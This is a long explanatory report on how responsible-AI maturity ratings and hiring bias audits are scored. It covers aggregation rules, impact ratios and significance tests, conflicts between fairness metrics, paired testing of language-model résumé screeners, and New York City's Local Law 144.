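The example also has an inconsistency that shows why a rating is hard to interpret without its scale. On the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 5, Duolingo's 3 is the midpoint. But the appendix with the worked example describes a four-point scale, on which a 3 means that the evaluator "somewhat agrees" that the company does well on all three counts.

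The questionnaire produces average scores, either for each NIST heading or for each type of risk, such as privacy or fairness. These can be more informative than a total. A company that scores well on Govern and badly on the other three headings may have written policies that nobody carries out. A company that scores well on Govern and Manage but badly on Map and Measure may be working hard on the wrong risks.

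Dotan and colleagues expected "vast variations" in how evaluators would apply their guidelines, and thought some subjectivity was useful if evaluators explained their reasons. They then tried the model on a larger group in a hackathon, described in All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024). The 180 active participants submitted 54 evaluations, which the team used to revise the model. Participants could rate their own employer from internal information or any other company from public information. An exercise like this is a good way to find confusing instructions, but measuring agreement would require several people to rate the same company from the same evidence.

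Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) went further in *Responsible AI Maturity Model* and advised against any overall score. They used interviews and focus groups with 90 people to define 24 dimensions, each with five levels from Latent to Leading. A company must satisfy all the criteria for one level before moving to the next. They objected to averaging across dimensions because a 5 for software tools doesn't do as much good as a 5 for leadership and culture, and because progress on one dimension often depends on another. They also warned that the levels are not evenly spaced. Moving up from level 1 or 2 can mean creating a process from nothing, while moving up from level 3 or 4 might only mean formalising an existing one. Likelihood-times-impact scores have the same problem because they also use ordinal numbers.

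Vorvoreanu and colleagues suggested that senior leaders and working teams both rate every dimension, and that the company treat any disagreement as a sign of something to fix. This check takes little effort and counters a common weakness of these exercises, in which one senior manager answers for everyone. They meant the model to guide planning, not to punish anyone. A later version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), describes itself as "an initial step" towards a maturity model.

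Commercial scales are harder to examine. EY sells a Responsible AI Readiness Assessment that covers AI strategy, policies and procedures, governance and accountability, training and awareness, "ethical AI foundations", and third-party risk. The client gets a maturity level in each category and a list of next steps linked to the EU AI Act. EY doesn't explain in its public description how it turns answers into levels. None of the six categories clearly covers testing whether a system works, although "ethical AI foundations" could include it.

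| Scale | What the assessor rates | How a topic gets its level | How the levels combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA | 20 topics, four levels | Company meets all criteria for that level and every lower one | Mean |
| Dotan and colleagues | 60 statements or 9 topics, scored 1–5 | Points for coverage, robustness and input diversity | Averages by NIST heading or type of risk |
| Vorvoreanu and colleagues | 24 dimensions, five levels | Company meets all criteria for one level before the next | No overall score |
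| EY | 6 categories | Not stated | A level for each category |

### Mean, median or minimum?

Suppose a bank gets 5 out of 5 for leadership, policies, training and supplier checks, but 1 for testing its AI systems. Its overall rating could be 4.2, 5 or 1, depending on whether the assessor uses the mean, the median (the middle score) or the minimum. The table compares the bank with three other companies.

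| Company | Domain scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Two serious gaps | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Good at everything | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad at everything | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median does not show the bank's gap at all. The mean barely shows it, and ranks the bank above a company that scores 4 for everything, including testing.

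The mean is still useful for a company that wants to track its own progress from year to year, because it includes every score and rises when any domain improves. But it treats the levels as evenly spaced, and it lets a high score in one domain offset a low score in another, even though excellent training doesn't make up for never having tested a loan-scoring model.

The median depends only on the order of the maturity levels, so the steps between them don't have to be equal. It also limits the effect of one odd score, which helps when five assessors rate the same domain and one misreads the evidence. It is a poor way to combine scores from five different domains, because the odd score may be the most important one.

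Using the lowest domain score as the overall rating makes the bank's gap obvious, which is a strong argument for this method when any single failure could hurt people. But it also gives the bank the same rating as a company that is bad at everything. That company could fix four of its five domains without improving its rating, which gives managers little encouragement.

A sensible compromise is to report all five domain scores and withhold a good overall rating from any company that scores below a set minimum in domains such as testing. Buyers who receive only the total should ask for the domain scores, and should give the total little weight if the assessor won't provide them.

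### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University chose the minimum for the method they designed in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The method is for outside assessors, and they published all of it, from the interview questions to the report template. It rates a single AI system, but much of the rating depends on how the organisation built and runs that system. A university centre sponsored by PwC, which has an interest in the assurance market, partly funded the work.

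The assessor starts by finding the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers (who fit the system into existing work), end-users, and the communities it affects. One person may have several roles. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original case for building it to monitoring after launch. A grid shows how involved each role should be at each stage, so the assessor knows whom to question most closely about it. The assessor also collects artefacts, meaning the data, source code, models, test results and documents.

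The assessor then grades the organisation on the 41 topics in the report template, which span five stages. Each topic gets a process grade, based on the interviews, and an outcome grade, based on the artefacts. Both grades use the levels Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

Separate grades for process and outcome are useful when assessing monitoring, for example. A team that has thought through all the critical aspects of monitoring, including data quality, model outputs and effects on people, rates Intermediate for process, but it rates Lagging for outcome if it has no monitoring system in place. With a single grade, this team could easily get a respectable mark for its plan.

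Some of these outcome grades, though, describe how the organisation works rather than how its AI system affects people. For example, the best outcome grade for monitoring requires a working monitoring system with alerts and regular interviews with users and affected people. Such monitoring is useful, but someone whom the AI system wrongly turned down for housing would probably consider the refusal to be the outcome.

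The assessor then rates each stage by its worst finding:

| Worst finding in the stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| The assessor could not grade a topic for lack of access | 1: Inadequate access to perform the evaluation |
| A topic is Lagging | 2: Falls short of baseline industry expectations |
| A topic is Basic | 3: Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Every topic is Intermediate or better | 4: Meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards |

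The lowest stage rating becomes the rating for the whole system. The bank in the earlier example would do badly here, as it should.

"Inadequate access" is the best idea in the framework. It resembles the disclaimer that financial auditors can give, which AI auditing mostly lacks. On many other scales, an assessor who can't see the test data has to guess, or give a low mark that looks the same as a mark for bad testing. When an assessor gives this rating, the reader knows that the assessor couldn't judge the testing. But because this rating takes priority over the others, a client who expects a 2 might prefer to withhold a file and get a 1. The report lists the grade for each topic, so a careful reader could still spot a Lagging grade elsewhere.

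The minimum is also very sensitive to mistakes when there are so many grades. Suppose an assessor wrongly marks a satisfactory topic as Lagging just 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. Over 82 grades, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98⁸², or about 81%, so most systems that are satisfactory on every topic would get a 2. The framework also gives all topics equal weight, so a Lagging grade for documentation lowers the rating as much as one for preventing harm. An assessor using this rule should recheck every grade that decides the result.

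### Two pilots and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency, three of whom were end-users. Interviews lasted one to two hours.

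The interviews turned up problems that a review of the model alone would probably have missed. According to its leader, the document tool existed largely because the business wanted to show that it was "doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Its developers had not consulted the intended users properly, and a designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Both projects had lost people. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, which left gaps in what people remembered about it.

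These findings suggest that the interviews work, but they are little help in judging the other half of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they had no basis for the outcome grades. On a strict reading of their own rules, both systems should have received "inadequate access".

The first pilot was also not an independent test of the grading scheme. Kim and colleagues used its interviews to help design the scheme, then applied it to the same system and revised the questions before starting the second pilot. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but a scheme will naturally fit the case that helped shape it. The researchers interviewed no one from the communities affected by either tool. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

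The six experts came from finance, a car company and a non-profit, and the researchers found them through their professional networks. Each gave an opinion after a ten-minute presentation, without trying the method. Most thought it was comprehensive and easy to learn. One liked the separation of process from outcome, since people usually "fight over" which one an assessor should examine. Three expected differences in assessors' skills and judgement to cause errors, and one said such errors could be "quite severe". Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

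Kim and colleagues call this evidence "exploratory" because they wanted to see whether the method was usable and could find real problems. They did not test whether it makes systems better. Both pilots were retrospective assessments of existing projects, and two projects and six opinions are too few to generalise from. Nobody compared two assessors' grades for the same system either, which matters a great deal because one low grade decides the result.

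### How companies rate themselves

Most published figures on maturity come from surveys of executives. One of the largest surveys, reported in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. The researchers came from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, which supported the work financially. All the companies had annual revenue of roughly half a billion dollars or more, and the respondents were senior executives with some insight into their company's responsible-AI decisions.

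The researchers gave each company two scores out of 100. The organisational score covers matters such as governance, risk management and training. Each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as bias mitigation and defences against attacks. A safeguard earns 100 points if the company has fully put it into operation and 0 otherwise, and this score is also an average. Reuel and colleagues chose not to weight the safeguards because their importance depends on the context. The results were:

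| Level | Score | Organisational | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0–12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5–100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

No company reached the top level on both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies have formal structures but lag in putting them into practice, so they may look better prepared than they are.

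That is believable, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. A company halfway through everything could score 50 for organisational maturity, where partial progress counts, and 0 for operational maturity, where it doesn't.

Another flaw in the operational score is that it can favour companies that name fewer risks, because the researchers asked about safeguards only for the risks that each respondent called relevant. Suppose one company names two risks, with eight possible safeguards, and has six of them in place. It scores 75. A more cautious company names five risks, with 20 possible safeguards, and has nine in place. It scores 45, although it has more safeguards. Only 29% of respondents selected fairness as a relevant risk, and the rest could have no protection against bias without losing points. Companies that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. The researchers suggested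 that more risks make the work harder, but the scoring method may be part of the explanation.

Grouping the answers differently gives a different result. Accenture's *Responsible AI From Compliance To Confidence* (2024), which also reports on a survey of 1,000 companies with Stanford, places 8% at the stage of having principles, 78% at the stage of having built a programme, 14% at the stage of having put responsible AI into practice, and none at the top stage, "pioneers". Depending on the chart, a reader could reasonably describe most of these companies as well organised or almost all of them as unprepared.

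An older survey, published by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2021, found that many companies overrate their progress. Executives from 1,034 large organisations chose one of four descriptions of their organisation's overall progress, from "no progress" to "fully implemented", and answered 21 more detailed questions. BCG used the detailed answers to sort the organisations into four stages and found that about 55% were less advanced than they believed. Of those claiming full implementation, 54% had overestimated their progress.

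Both ratings came from the same person, so this is not a comparison with an outside inspection. BCG showed that executives' general impressions were more favourable than their own detailed answers, which is a good reason to ask detailed questions. The 55% also depends on how BCG matched descriptions such as "partially implemented" to its own stages. If the executives were also too generous in their detailed answers, the true figure would be higher.

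In a newer survey, PwC (2025) found that 61% of 310 US business leaders placed their organisations in the top two stages of responsible AI, but these were again self-ratings. None of these surveys had an outsider rate the same companies from their files and systems, which a proper comparison would require.

Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis of large companies' public disclosures for 2022, in which 76% of the companies reported AI ethics commitments, ethics staff or contributions to public debate, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Companies may do more than they disclose, but it is hard to see why so many would publicise their principles and not mention their records if they kept them.

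### Does a mature process make AI safer?

A buyer who pays for a maturity rating usually wants to know whether a company's AI will treat people well. Better processes plausibly help, because a team that monitors its model is more likely to notice when it starts making mistakes, and a company that has practised switching a model off can limit the damage. Kim and colleagues rely on this reasoning, which they regard as widely accepted, but they do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes.

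A company can do nearly everything a maturity scale requires and still run a harmful system. Under Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire, a company earns credit for regularly evaluating and documenting bias. It would earn that credit even if its tests showed every quarter that its hiring tool rejects far more qualified women than men. Another statement concerns whether the system's fairness "meets our standards", which the company sets itself. The researchers deliberately let companies set these standards because what counts as fair depends on the context. They admit that this leaves room for "ethics washing", in which a company looks responsible without reducing harm.

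Comparing incidents at mature and immature companies wouldn't by itself show whether higher maturity reduces harm. GSMA advises companies with bigger plans for AI to aim for higher maturity, so the highest-rated operators may also be the ones that let AI make decisions about customers. They could have more incidents than a beginner that uses only three AI office tools, even if their processes prevent many others. They may also be better at noticing and recording incidents. A fair comparison would need companies with similar AI systems and the same way of counting harm.

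Much of the evidence that sellers offer concerns business results, which don't measure safety. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives and linked better responsible-AI governance to better business outcomes, but it relied on the executives' own reports. Respondents to the Accenture survey estimated that AI-related revenue would grow by 18% on average once a company became fully mature, but they were guessing, because no company had reached that stage.

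The document-tagging pilot comes closer, because its developers failed to consult users and then produced a tool that nobody wanted. But it is one case, and everyone the researchers interviewed already knew how the project had ended. Kim and colleagues say a true test would be a randomised study over several years. Assessors would apply the framework to some systems, help the organisations carry out the recommendations, and check whether those systems improved more than others. This would be expensive, and companies would have to agree to it.

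In the meantime, buyers can at least use a high rating to work out what to ask for. A company that rates well for testing and monitoring should have years of results on file, and buyers can learn more from those results than from the rating.

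## How do fairness metrics become a bias-audit result?

A buyer of a hiring tool should ask for its test results, which usually start with the rate at which the tool selects people from each group. The auditor divides one group's rate by another's and compares the ratio with a threshold, most often 0.8. The result also depends on which cut-off, sample and measure of fairness the auditor chose, and a reader who sees only "pass" can't tell what those choices were.

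### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool selects or moves to the next stage:

Selection rate = members selected ÷ members assessed

Some tools only give each candidate a score, and the employer decides what to do with it. For these tools, New York City's bias-audit law uses a scoring rate. This is the share of the group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample:

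Scoring rate = members scoring above the sample median ÷ members scored

The auditor then compares each group with the group that did best:

Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8.

The 0.8 threshold comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, long before anyone sold AI hiring tools. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. For example, if a company advertised widely to women and attracted many who lacked a required licence, women's selection rate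 would fall even though the tool treated each applicant as before.

Auditors also need to check combinations of groups. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 20 white men, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 20 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 30%, and so do Black and white candidates, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. But the ratio for Black women is 0.5, because their selection rate is half the highest group's. New York requires ratios for these combined groups, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

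### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not whether chance could explain it. For that, an auditor can use a significance test. A common one divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary from sample to sample by luck:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

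Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people assessed in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool really had the same selection rate for both groups, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a retailer's tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 69 of 300 women (23%). The impact ratio is 0.23 ÷ 0.30 = 0.77. Overall, the tool selected 189 of 700 people, or 27%, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points for the gap between the two rates. The gap is 7 points, so z is about 2.1. The table compares the retailer with a small law firm and a very large delivery company.

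| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% range for the ratio | z | Extra women selected at the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 69 of 300 (23%) | 0.77 | 0.59–0.99 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Law firm | 12 of 40 (30%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 0.78 | 0.35–1.74 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Delivery company | 20,000 of 40,000 (50%) | 19,200 of 40,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7 | 800 |

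The retailer fails both tests. The law firm has almost the same ratio, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be luck. If its tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.89. In samples this small, a tool that gave every applicant the same 27% chance of selection would produce a ratio below 0.8, for one sex or the other, more than half the time.

The delivery company has the opposite result. Its ratio of 0.96 is well above the threshold, but the sample is so large that chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. That doesn't settle whether a difference of two percentage points matters. The difference is small for any one applicant, but it adds up to 800 women.

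An auditor should therefore report the counts, both selection rates, the ratio with its range, the significance test and the number of people affected. For the law firm, the auditor should report that the data are inconclusive. In such cases, under the federal guidelines, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. New York's guidance lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, but it doesn't set a standard for statistical significance.

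More comparisons also produce more false alarms, as with the many grades in the Carnegie Mellon framework. Ten independent tests at the 5% level on a tool with no real disparities have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The audit report should state how many comparisons the auditor made, including those that found no significant disparity.

### Why the rule doesn't settle the legal question

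The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which gaps deserve attention. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, says it "is not intended as a legal definition". A tool can be lawful or unlawful on either side of the 0.8 threshold.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. A disparate impact claim has three steps. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio helps only with the first step, and it doesn't prove what caused the disparity.

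The rule's official standing is now also in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they allow employers to be held liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push them towards decisions based on race. The office would still accept statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

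The opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its guidelines, and the proposal went to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

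Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that this makes it harder for employers to decide whether to test at all. Adjusting results by race in response to a bad ratio was already risky. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case of New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. A low ratio is a good reason to find out which part of the tool causes the gap and whether that part predicts job performance, but a poor reason to change one group's scores.

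### What the median can miss

The scoring rate is convenient for a vendor whose clients use different cut-offs, because the auditor doesn't have to pick one. But it tests the tool as if every employer advanced the top half of its applicants, and many advance far fewer.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the audited impact ratio is 1.0. The employer has time for only 20 interviews and invites the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women. The selection rates are 15% and 5%, so the impact ratio in practice is 0.33. The auditor calculated the ratio correctly but used the median as the cut-off, which the employer never does.

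*Local Law 144*, a 2023 paper named after the New York law, shows how two groups can be equally likely to score above the average but not equally likely to be selected. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues wrote it at Holistic AI, a London company. In one of their theoretical examples, both groups have an average score of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in one group and 14 in the other. Half of each group scores above 50. If an employer took only people who scored above 65, it would select about 14% of the group with the wider spread and 0.6% of the other.

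They then looked for the problem in real data from a recruitment company, whose ten models had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100. The company's actual cut-off was 50. Testing each model for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 settings. In three of them, the actual cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for a group that the median test had cleared. In a fourth, the median test flagged a group that the actual cut-off did not.

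Among the three cases that the median test missed, the largest difference was for candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the actual cut-off. The difference for Black candidates was small, with ratios of 0.800 and 0.786. The two tests mostly agreed, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues expected little difference. The median test is more likely to miss such cases when an employer takes only the top few per cent of candidates.

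The city's first draft of its rules compared groups' average scores, which is a worse method because adding the same number of points to everyone's score changes the ratio without changing anyone's rank. If two groups average 20 and 30 points, the ratio is 0.67. Adding 50 points to every score raises it to 70 ÷ 80, or 0.88.

Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under one of the company's models, that share was only 33%. These measures use much more of the data, but in their basic form they weight a cut-off that advances 95% of applicants the same as one that advances 5%. When the employer's cut-off is known, Filippi and colleagues recommend testing that instead. If a vendor doesn't know the cut-off, it could publish the ratios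 for the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so that each client can find the ratio for the cut-off closest to its own.

### Error rates, calibration and the choice between them

To find out whether a tool picks the right people from each group, an auditor needs to know who was suitable. Impact ratios alone don't show this, because a tool that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample, despite being useless for finding suitable people.

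Error-rate metrics compare the tool's mistakes across groups, such as the share of suitable candidates it rejects or the share of unsuitable candidates it selects. Calibration metrics check whether scores match outcomes in each group. If a tool gives people an 80% chance of doing the job well, about 80% of them should do it well, whether they are men or women. For a tool that only selects or rejects, a similar but simpler check is to compare the share of selected candidates who are suitable.

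A tool usually can't equalise all of these if the groups have different base rates (shares of suitable people), even though each sounds like something a fair tool should equalise. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable for a job, and 30 of 100 in group B. The table shows three possible tools, with the figure for group A first.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 56 and 38 | 60 and 30 | 45 and 45 |
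| Suitable people selected | 48 and 24 | 48 and 24 | 42 and 27 |
| Share of suitable people selected | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 70% and 90% |
| Share of unsuitable people selected | 20% and 20% | 30% and 9% | 7.5% and 26% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 86% and 63% | 80% and 80% | 93% and 60% |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Tool 1 has equal error rates, but a smaller share of the people it selects from group B are suitable. People selected by Tool 2 are equally likely to be suitable in either group, but unsuitable people in group A are more than three times as likely to be selected as those in group B. Only Tool 3 satisfies the four-fifths rule, and it rejects 30% of the suitable people in group A compared with 10% in group B.

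Better engineering can shrink these conflicts, but it can't remove them unless the tool becomes perfect. If b is the base rate, t the share of suitable people selected and f the share of unsuitable people selected, then:

Share of those selected who are suitable = bt ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f]

If two groups have the same t and f but different values of b, the results must differ unless the tool selects no unsuitable people (f = 0) or no suitable people (t = 0).

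Choosing a metric is therefore a value judgement about which mistakes matter most. A suitable applicant would probably care most about the chance of being wrongly rejected. The employer may care more about how many of the people it hires do the job well. Someone who thinks unequal schooling caused the different base rates might argue for equal selection rates. Auditors can't resolve this with statistics, but they can say which metric they used, who chose it and how the tool performs on the others.

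Hiring audits often measure only selection rates because the data for other metrics are missing. Filippi and colleagues considered only outcomes because they did not assume access to true labels, meaning records of who was really suitable. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. For those it hired, it usually has managers' ratings, which may be biased. If they are, a low error rate shows only that the tool's results match the managers' ratings.

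### From a ratio to "pass" or green

New York's law doesn't set a pass mark or require an employer to act on a bad result. When an auditor's report or a software dashboard shows "pass" or a green light, someone has added a rule, usually by borrowing the 0.8 threshold. Similarly, Filippi and colleagues mark ratios below 0.8 in red in their tables.

The rule can matter as much as the data. These are the verdicts for the three employers under four rules that an auditor could defend, where "significant" means a z of 2 or more:

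| Rule | Retailer | Law firm | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail if the ratio is below 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Fail if the gap is significant | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Fail only if both are true | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fail if either is true | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The law firm's "pass" under the middle two rules is especially misleading because there is too little data to show much either way. A third result, "inconclusive", would be more accurate.

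A colour also hides how far a ratio is from the threshold, since 0.79 and 0.30 are both red. A green result can hide a very large difference in rejection rates, because employers that advance nearly everyone will nearly always pass. If a tool advances 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, but women are ten times as likely to be rejected (20% versus 2%).

Small gaps can also build up over several stages of hiring. Suppose a screening tool has a ratio of 0.85 for women, and the interviews that follow also have a ratio of 0.85. Each stage passes on its own, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Under the federal guidelines, the agencies look first at the total selection process and usually don't examine its parts if the total shows no adverse impact. An audit of an AI tool alone covers only one stage, so a pass is weak evidence about who gets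 hired.

To reach an overall verdict, the auditor must also combine the results for different groups. If the auditor averages the ratios, a large group with a good ratio can hide a small one with a bad ratio, just as a mean can hide a failed domain in a maturity rating. If one bad ratio is enough to fail a tool, many tools will fail by chance because of small groups. The auditor can avoid this choice by publishing every group's ratio and count, which takes only one table.

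### When a language model reads the applications

A conventional screening model learns from an employer's past ratings of candidates, but a large language model can rate applicants using only a job description and a few instructions. The employer can change how it rates them by rewriting those instructions, so an audit of the model alone doesn't cover the tool that recruiters use. The auditor has to test the model, the instructions and the cut-off together.

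Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tried this on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements, each applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's video interview. The model wrote a summary and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

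The impact ratios depended on the cut-off, so an employer could change the finding without changing the model. When only a 5 counted as selection, the model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones, and women over men, although these estimates were imprecise. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better and the sexes were nearly equal. With a cut-off of 3, the groups differed little.

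These ratios can't separate bias in the model from real differences between applicants. Gaebler and colleagues therefore also ran a correspondence experiment, a method long used to detect discrimination by human employers. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, changing the name, pronouns and other strong signals of race or sex but keeping the qualifications the same. They gave them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

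The models generally rated the women's versions moderately higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones. Mistral's models had smaller racial gaps. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the instructions were reworded, when the model was told to follow anti-discrimination rules, and when the Texas district was replaced with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

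The models in this experiment are now several generations old, and other studies from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction, so the results are a weak guide to what a tool sold in 2026 will do. The method will stay useful longer, because an auditor can repeat it on any model before an employer uses it, without knowing any real applicant's race or sex.

Paired tests can also find an effect that the four-fifths rule would pass. Suppose an auditor gives a model 400 applications, each in a man's and a woman's version. The model recommends both versions of 100 applications, neither version of 250, only the man's version of 35, and only the woman's version of 15. The selection rates are 135 and 115 out of 400, so the ratio is 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But because the qualifications in each pair are identical, the significance test uses only the 50 split decisions,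 and it gives z = (35 − 15) ÷ √50, or about 2.8. Some of the splits may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. The auditor can measure how often this happens by running identical applications twice, but randomness alone should not favour men.

Passing a paired test is still limited evidence of fairness. If the vendor removes names and pronouns before the model reads an application, swapping them has no effect, so the tool will pass even if other details, such as a women's college or a sports team, influence the rating. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from the real applications made little difference to the adverse-impact results.

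Rankings and summaries need further tests. For a ranking, the auditor should set the cut-off at the number of candidates recruiters actually look at, and should shuffle the order in which the model receives the applications in case the order affects the result. Under the federal guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test to screen people out may not justify using it to rank them. A summary has no selection rate. If a model calls one candidate "experienced" and an identical one "adequate", the effect appears only when a recruiter reads the summaries and decides whom to call. To measure it, the auditor could give recruiters summaries of paired applications, without telling them which version they have, and compare how often they choose to interview each group.

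## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have some of their hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Most commercial assessments are confidential, so the law gives outsiders a rare chance to see what auditors produce and how well a regulator checks it.

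### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, passed in 2021, covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people. The law applies if an employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement when screening people for jobs or promotion. It exempts tools such as spam filters and spreadsheets.

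An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The audit must report at least the selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A vendor can arrange an audit for its clients to rely on, but the legal duty stays with the employer. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, doesn't approve auditors. Auditors must be impartial, must have had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and must have no significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

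Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group. It also includes the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer can keep the rest of the audit private.

Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use a tool, and must tell them which qualifications it will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but as Wright and colleagues point out, the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough, so many applicants may never see it.

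The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The total could be higher, because failure to give notice is a separate violation and the law doesn't make clear whether each applicant adds another.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool. The employer may still be breaking discrimination law, which other agencies enforce, and anyone who wants to sue could use the published ratio as evidence. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had promised employers any protection for results they published to comply with a local law. An employer that expects a low ratio may see the fine for not complying as the smaller risk.

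### How employers decide whether they are covered

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgment. New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, has an example of each. In the last one, recruiters choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

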